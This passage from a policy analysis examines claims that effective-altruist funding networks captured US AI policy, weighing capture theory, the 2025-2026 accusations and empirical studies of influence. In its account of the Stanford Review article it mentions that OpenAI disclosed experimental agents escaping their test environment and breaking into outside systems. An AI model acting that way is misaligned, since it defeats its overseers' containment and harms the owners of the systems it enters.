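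Zwetsloot gives a good reason to have outside fellows, but he does not explain why Horizon had to depend so heavily on one donor at first. Offices could adopt Skaggs's remedy, full disclosure, without losing any expertise. Horizon already disclosed some of what Skaggs wanted. Its website carried a biography of Blumenthal's fellow, from which Politico learned that the fellow had come from OpenAI.

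In 2026 the argument spread to the organisations that test AI models. Some proposed bills would have the US government license independent evaluators. ethanelasky (2026), in *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, described conditions that people involved in drafting had suggested:

- evaluators could not take money from funders affiliated with AI companies;
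- they would have to wait before hiring former employees of those companies, even ones who owned no shares;
- they would have to be for-profit businesses.

The ban on affiliated money might exclude every group that Coefficient Giving funds, because Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. The post warned that the conditions together could shut out METR, a nonprofit that investigates dangerous behaviour in AI models, and similar organisations such as Apollo Research. An AI company could then choose a weaker evaluator and cite that evaluator's government licence. The account is second-hand, from conversations whose participants the writer could not name, and the final text may differ. The rule about funders at least addresses a recognisable conflict of interest, but the for-profit condition would create a new one if evaluators came to depend on fees from the companies they judge.

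### Identity, status and relationships

Even a network without any financial stake could influence officials in the ways Kwak calls cultural capture.

Kwak expects officials to trust people they identify with. A Horizon fellow works inside the office under its senior aides, so colleagues are likely to think of the fellow, unlike a lobbyist, as one of them. RAND had a similar advantage when it sent drafts of the executive order to the Biden White House, because Jeff Alstott and Jason Matheny had worked there together. But Kwak's bank regulators identified with the businesses they supervised, whereas a Senate aide who identifies with a Horizon fellow identifies with a policy specialist and would not necessarily sympathize with Anthropic.

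Kwak also thinks officials' ideas of their own role affect their decisions. A bank regulator who sees himself as the steward of an efficient market will reach different conclusions from one who sees himself as the defender of the "little guy", even if both want ordinary people to prosper. In AI policy, one official might see his role as preventing catastrophes and another as protecting people from biased software. The fellowship's 2021 request for alignment with Open Philanthropy's priorities would have favoured applicants focused on catastrophes.

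**Status.** Senators can rarely check a technical claim about biological weapons, so they have to judge the person who makes it. After hearing Alstott of RAND and others testify in September 2023, Senator Mitt Romney said they had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". RAND's reputation may have contributed to his reaction, but the evidence may have too, and deferring to expert witnesses is often sensible. Researchers who study AI's present harms also had status. Raji attended the Senate's closed forum on AI, and Venkatasubramanian had helped write a White House document.

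**Relationships.** Kwak quotes the blogger Steve Randy Waldman, who left a 2009 Treasury meeting more sympathetic to the officials there and concluded that he had been "corrupted, a little", though the only material benefit was cookies. Months of working together should have a stronger effect than one meeting. Fellowships also give a cause the lasting presence that consumer groups lacked when agencies were writing the bank rules. But a fellow who spends every day with a senator's staff may instead adopt their loyalties. The marriage between Holden Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei might make Open Philanthropy friendlier to Anthropic, but it gives officials no personal reason to favor the company.

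All this makes cultural capture plausible but doesn't show that it happened. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) conceded that the case for cultural capture in finance has the same problem.

### Persuasion or capture?

The main objection to the charge is that a donor is not a regulated industry, and that officials who find an argument convincing have not been captured. The point about donors is only partly right. Carpenter and Moss accept that activists can capture a regulator if they value safety more highly than the public does. But an accuser then has to show that the public values safety less, and recent polls make that hard. In a Pew survey cited by R Street, 57 percent of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high, and 25 percent said the same of its benefits. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports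 a Politico poll in which 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Neither poll shows that people want licensing, and both came after the 2023 licensing debate.

Kwak treats persuasion as the main rival explanation to capture even for the banks, since officials may have been "genuinely persuaded" that free markets served the public. He suggests that an official who acts out of self-interest will switch sides for a better offer, while one who has adopted the ideas of a prestigious group is hard to move with money or argument. So one test of persuasion is whether officials change their minds when shown good contrary evidence. Another is whether they would have accepted the same argument from a stranger with no standing.

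Nobody has run such tests on congressional offices, but one can still ask whether officials heard the other side and knew who was speaking to them. Lawmakers did hear opposing views. In late September 2023, Public Citizen, the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups held a Capitol Hill briefing on AI and civil rights, which Senator Cory Booker attended. The record on openness is worse, since Alstott did not want his name publicly attached to the licensing proposal.

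The broad definition of ideological capture requires only that officials adopt an outside group's beliefs, so it would apply to the critics as well. The groups at the September briefing also shared an outlook and wanted lawmakers to act on it. Venkatasubramanian held firm views about present harms and helped write White House policy on them. Few people would call either case capture. Anyone who accuses effective altruists of capture but not their critics has to point to something other than beliefs, such as the Anthropic shares or the undisclosed authorship.

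Raji's complaint about resources does not depend on motive. She called effective altruists "so organized" and ideologically uniform, and said they had far more money and influence than her own loose alliance. Venkatasubramanian compared their methods to those of Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, who had built a similar network in Washington. Stigler identified the problem of unequal organisation in 1971. There is better evidence for it here than for the claim that anyone has been captured, and it can distort policy even if every fellow is honest.

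### The accusations of 2025 and 2026

Researchers who study AI's present harms have kept up their criticism. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but argue that extreme claims about AI, both hopeful and fearful, undermine its governance. By then the accusation also had powerful supporters in the Trump administration.

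David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in an October 2025 post on X of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. In September 2026, as Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned publicly about AI, Sacks told CBS News that concern about the technology was "becoming a panic". The researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had set off a new debate about AI rules, and Sacks also suggested that someone had "orchestrated" it, according to Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*.

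Bolt (2026) reported in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* that Sacks also asked why companies that wanted to slow down needed the government's permission. The obvious answer is that a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. An honest company would therefore request a rule that binds everyone, but so would a company that wanted to freeze the market, so, as in Yandle's model, the motive can't be inferred from the request.

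Other officials attacked the movement's beliefs more than its commercial ties. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused it of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission, and the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, called its ideology "dangerous". Fortune's reporters described these attacks as a way to discredit wider public anxiety about AI before that anxiety led to legislation. If that was the aim, the attacks had not worked so far, as the reporters found that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the campaign began.

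The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, made the most detailed case for a coordinated campaign. Wang (2026), in *INVESTIGATION*, examined *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter in which more than a thousand employees of AI companies called for slower automated AI development. Two nonprofits helped organise the letter. The article linked Page Hedley, a leader of one of them, to effective altruism through his account on the movement's forum, a 2016 conference talk and a former job at a grantmaker. These links are good evidence that Hedley belongs to the movement, but they are not evidence of a secret plan. The letter also came soon after OpenAI disclosed that its experimental agents had escaped their test environment and broken into outside systems. That disclosure would have prompted campaigners to act whether or not they were coordinating.

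A third group of critics fears that effective altruists will be too gentle with AI companies. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argued that humanists should lead instead, because the movement is too close to AI companies and too willing to let AI take charge of the future. The next day Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, objected that Anthropic's stock market listing had made many employees with ties to the movement very rich. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) complained from the left that the movement's money increasingly goes to its own members.

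Moskovitz's defence of his investment in 2023 is one reply to Williams. He argued that investing in a company can draw attention to safety and help make progress on it. The Stanford Review's evidence offers a second reply. If people from the movement did help to organise *Pacing the Frontier*, some of them were asking the government to restrain the companies that Williams says they are too close to. But Williams's concern has become harder to dismiss, because the listing gives employees who hold shares a larger stake in Anthropic's success.

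Sacks and his allies face a similar accusation. Sacks co-chairs the president's science council. In *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026), the Revolving Door Project, a group that tracks corporate influence on government, counted one scientist on the council and twelve technology executives and investors, including Marc Andreessen and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Sacks's financial disclosure showed 449 investments in AI, although he and his firm had sold more than $200 million in cryptocurrency holdings. While he was the White House's AI adviser, he helped negotiate a deal that let Nvidia sell chips to China and the United Arab Emirates.

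This case fits the theory of capture better than the case against Horizon does, because the people advising the government own or run the companies that its rules affect. Kwak's mechanisms are also easy to find. Huang said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had called him and his company national treasures and offered him access to the administration, and that he had received it "every single time I called". In December 2025 Huang urged lawmakers to oppose a bill that would have let states regulate AI, and a week later Trump signed an executive order against state AI rules. As with Alstott's email and the gift to RAND, the timing does not prove that one led to the other.

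Anyone who accuses the administration of capture must also show that its policy harms the public. Its officials fear that regulation would make the United States lose its lead over China. Like the bank regulators' case for cheaper credit, this is a claim about the public interest.

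## What is known about its effect on policy?

No published study appears to measure how much people funded by Open Philanthropy changed AI policy, for example by comparing congressional offices that had Horizon fellows with offices that did not. Researchers have measured similar influence on judges and financial supervisors, and they have tested some of the claims in the dispute over AI.

### What would count as proof

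The usual way to look for capture is to check whether an agency's decisions match what an industry wanted. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, Daniel Carpenter (2014) warns that such a match can have innocent explanations. Officials may be representing their constituents, they may have good reasons to treat some firms differently, or the industry and the public may want the same thing.

Moss and Carpenter give an example in *Conclusion*, the last chapter of the same book. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, and later scholars assumed that existing stations had arranged this to keep out competitors. When Moss and a colleague checked the historical record, they found no evidence that the stations had applied improper pressure. The stations had little need to, because listeners and radio manufacturers also supported the decision.

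Claims of influence are also weak evidence when they come from people with a stake in the matter. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railroad president, advising him not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would come to see things the railroads' way. Scholars have since quoted the letter as a sign of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it contains only a prediction. Jason Matheny's remark that RAND's analyses had "informed" the executive order is better evidence because he was describing work already done, but he had a reason to claim credit.

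It is also hard to agree on what the public interest is. In an essay for ProMarket, Carpenter suggested defining it by the laws Congress has passed, so capture would mean an industry pulling policy away from a statute's purpose. That could work for drug regulation. But in 2023 Congress had not passed a law on how to regulate advanced AI, so each side measured policy against its own idea of what the public needed.

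Coglianese argues in *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* that what people see as capture depends on their definitions, their values and their assumptions about what would otherwise have happened. Yackee (2022) studied 41 regulations and guidance documents from the Food and Drug Administration, and argues in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* that groups are more likely to call a process captured when they have lost. The number of people who allege capture in AI policy is therefore a poor measure of how much capture there is.

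### Influence on judges and bank supervisors

The best evidence that outside funders can change official decisions by spreading ideas comes from American courts. From 1976 to 1998, the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges ran a two-week economics course with substantial funding from corporations and pro-business foundations. The institute paid for judges to stay at a beachside hotel and invited their families. By 1990, 40 percent of federal judges had attended the course.

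Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, linked the attendance records to published appeals court opinions and a million criminal sentences. To isolate the course's effect, they compared how judges' decisions changed after it with the decisions of other judges on the same court in the same year. Courts assign cases more or less at random, so attending judges did not simply start hearing different cases. The course was also oversubscribed and took applicants in order, which made it less likely that judges attended just as their views were changing anyway.

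After the course, judges used more economic language in their opinions and voted against regulatory agencies more often, especially in labour and environmental cases. They also became more likely to send offenders to prison. Ash and colleagues cannot completely rule out that judges chose when to attend for reasons related to their later decisions, and some of the effect may come from advanced courses that judges took afterwards.

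This is strong evidence of influence, but it doesn't show whether the influence was capture. Ash and colleagues think economics was especially effective at persuading judges because it is a rigorous social science. The lecturers included the liberal Paul Samuelson as well as Milton Friedman, though one regular instructor recalled that the liberals were given topics far from their own. A critic who calls the result capture would still have to show that the judges' new hostility to regulators harmed the public.

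A Horizon fellow is more like a judge's clerk than a lecturer. Ash and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Bonica and others, which found that changes in the ideology of a Supreme Court justice's clerks sometimes shift the justice's votes. So it is reasonable to think that staff can influence the people they work for, even when those people have firm views and the final say.

Veltrop and de Haan (2014) came closer to testing Kwak's idea about identity in *I just cannot get you out of my head*. They surveyed supervisors at two Dutch financial supervisory institutions, where about half the staff came from the industry. Supervisors who had worked in finance identified with it more, and those who identified with it performed worse at their jobs. The relationship was weaker among supervisors with a strong professional identity of their own.

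This study involved real supervisors, unlike the laboratory experiments Kwak relied on. But a survey can't establish cause as well as the judges' records can, and a supervisor's poor performance is not the same as a change in policy. Both authors also worked at the Dutch central bank, which supervises banks.

Researchers could study Horizon in a similar way to the economics course. They could track the bills, hearing questions and public statements of congressional offices before and after a fellow arrived, and compare them with those of offices that had asked for a fellow and not received one. Simply comparing offices with and without fellows would probably exaggerate the effect, because an office that wants an AI specialist is likely to be planning work on AI already. The sample would also be small, since the Washington Examiner counted only fifteen fellows in congressional offices.

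### Did existential risk crowd out present harms?

Critics also say that concern about existential risk has drawn attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and privacy violations. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break this claim into steps. Talk of extinction is supposed to increase hype and investment, let technology executives dominate the debate, focus public discussion on future risks and lead politicians to legislate for those risks instead of current ones.

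They find the evidence for these steps weak. For example, investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than warnings about extinction. Co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The institute therefore has a stake in the answer, although readers can check the reasoning.

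Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, most in the United States and the rest in Britain. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about existential risks. Others read about immediate harms or AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing consistent across topics.

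Participants who read about existential risks became more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe. Their ratings rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently become less worried about immediate harms, which participants in every group considered more likely than catastrophes.

The one contrary result came from the second experiment, where headlines about existential risk lowered people's ratings of how serious immediate harms would be by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This effect fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and the larger third experiment found no such effect. On balance, the experiments are good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines does not make people care less about bias or misinformation.

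The survey results are much weaker evidence about Congress. A survey participant can give every risk a high score, but a Senate committee can hold only so many hearings, and a senator has only a few staff who understand AI. An office may spend its time on biological weapons even if everyone there cares as much about bias as before. A few headlines also influence people much less than a colleague who works on catastrophic risks every day does.

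*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) covers six hearings on AI that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. The three witnesses at the second hearing, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, were all prominent voices on AI risk. But the subcommittee gave one whole hearing to journalism and another to election deepfakes, both of which concern present harms.

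Leach does conclude that the hearings obscured existing harms such as discrimination and environmental damage. But the study attributes this to three ideas that industry witnesses promoted and senators took up:

- AI will bring enormous benefits;
- its development is inevitable;
- American companies must stay ahead of foreign rivals.

The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, had a Horizon fellow and supported licensing, yet he said at the second hearing that he did not expect a pause in AI development. Bengio and Russell, who testified that day, had signed the letter calling for one.

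Leach interprets selected statements from one subcommittee and starts from a critical view of the industry. The study doesn't measure how much time each subject received or show what senators would have discussed without the warnings about extinction. Still, it gives little support to the idea that those warnings were the main reason present harms lost attention.

The evidence from policy documents is mixed. Executive Order 14110 set reporting requirements for the largest models, but it also told agencies to address discrimination, privacy and harm to workers. By contrast, *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) reports that human rights protections in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI became weaker with each draft until they were optional. The final code still required developers of the most advanced models to assess certain severe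 risks, including loss of control over AI. The distraction claim predicts this outcome, although Birhane and colleagues present it as an example of governments weakening rules with industry's participation.

### Studies of influence on AI policy

Most research on capture in AI policy has looked at companies. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts from universities, government and civil society about how industry influences American policy. The experts mostly feared that capture would lead to weak regulation or none, or to regulation that put too much weight on some goals.

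| Form of industry influence | Interviews that raised it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Direct advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence on academics | 10 |
| Control of information | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |

These figures reflect what 17 experts believe is happening. That is too few people to represent the field, and their beliefs don't measure how often each method works. Seven of them thought that companies' status sways officials, which suggests that people who know AI policy find Kwak's theory plausible, but the interviews could not establish that any official had changed a decision for that reason.

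Wei was affiliated with RAND and Harvard Law School, and Wei's co-authors were all at Harvard. Critics accuse RAND, among other organisations, of spreading Open Philanthropy's influence, so its connection to a study of capture is relevant. The study's definition of capture matters more, because it counts only industry influence. The interviews therefore could not have settled whether a philanthropic donor had captured anyone.

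Birhane and colleagues listed 27 ways in which companies and governments undermine AI regulation, then looked for them in 100 news articles, 75 of which came from Reuters. They found 249 instances. The most common kinds were attempts to shape public debate and ways of getting around existing law. The most common accompanying arguments were that regulation stifles innovation, that rules are red tape and that the national interest requires lighter regulation.

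Birhane and colleagues say that the number 249 does not measure how much capture there is. Reporters cover what they find interesting, and private persuasion rarely makes the news. Most of the team work at universities, including Trinity College Dublin, Carnegie Mellon, Delft and Edinburgh. They presented the work at a conference on fairness and accountability, a field whose researchers often say that existential risk receives too much attention. They also urge the public to treat capture as an emergency, so they are no more neutral in this dispute than a researcher at RAND.

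Written comments to federal agencies provide a more direct record. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society organisations cited more research and law. This counts against the idea that companies overwhelm agencies with technical material through public comments alone. The study did not cover private meetings or unpublished drafts such as the licensing proposal that Jeff Alstott sent to congressional staff.

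Industry has far more lobbyists than safety groups do. Wei and colleagues cite a count showing that the number of people lobbying on AI in the United States rose by 120 percent between 2022 and 2023, and that industry organisations had hired 85 percent of them. The remaining 15 percent worked for all other groups, including safety groups, universities, unions and civil rights groups. Companies and their owners also spend heavily on elections. Birhane and colleagues note that Elon Musk gave $250 million to groups supporting Donald Trump before the 2024 election, and that a newer political fund, whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote industry-friendly policies.

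Open Philanthropy's money mostly went to things other than lobbying. Its gifts to RAND and CSET, at least $134 million in all, paid for research and training, which lobbying totals do not include. Musk's donations supported a candidate with views on many subjects besides AI. Comparing the totals therefore can't establish which side had more influence. The figures do show that the network had well-funded opponents, and any critics who thought otherwise were wrong. Still, a fellow who works in a senator's office may have more influence than several lobbyists who visit it.

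### What happened to the policies

**Licensing.** The Congress that received the 2023 licensing proposals ended in January 2025 without passing any of them. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires a shift in policy, so the licensing campaign was at most an attempt at capture. The campaign may have changed what Congress discussed, but nobody has measured that.

The reporting requirements in Executive Order 14110 are the best candidate for a policy that the network changed, because RAND staff supplied drafts. But the White House may have wanted the same rules anyway. The requirements also do not fit Stigler's theory well, because they gave the largest developers an extra duty and no obvious protection from competitors.

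Trump revoked the executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Some technology investors had wanted this, so industry may have influenced the decision. Moss and Carpenter call it "corrosive capture" when companies get rules weakened or removed, and think this is probably now more common than companies using rules to keep out competitors. But the Republican platform had promised to repeal the order, so the election is enough to explain the decision.

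In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with extinction risk, co-sponsored the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Anthropic gave it qualified support after amendments. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

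If safety rules mainly protected the leading AI companies, most of them should have welcomed California's SB 1047. The bill's failure better fits corrosive capture, in which industry weakens regulation. But academics and Democratic members of Congress had also opposed the bill, and Governor Newsom objected that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. To establish corrosive capture, a critic would have to show that lobbying, and not these arguments, defeated the bill.

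The Biden administration's restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which began in October 2022, are the most lasting policy in which people from the network played a leading part. They reduced Nvidia's sales, so they are a poor example of capture by the chip industry, though Anthropic later supported them. The first Trump administration had already restricted sales of chip technology to the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC before Matheny and Benjamin Buchanan entered the White House, so concern about China's military was enough to produce some controls. Buchanan may have affected how strict the Biden administration's restrictions were or when they came, but that is harder to establish.

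The later decision to let Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China fits industry capture better. Nvidia asked for access to the Chinese market, its chief executive had frequent contact with senior officials, and the policy moved in the company's favour. It is still disputed whether the policy also moved away from the public interest, because the administration argued that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.
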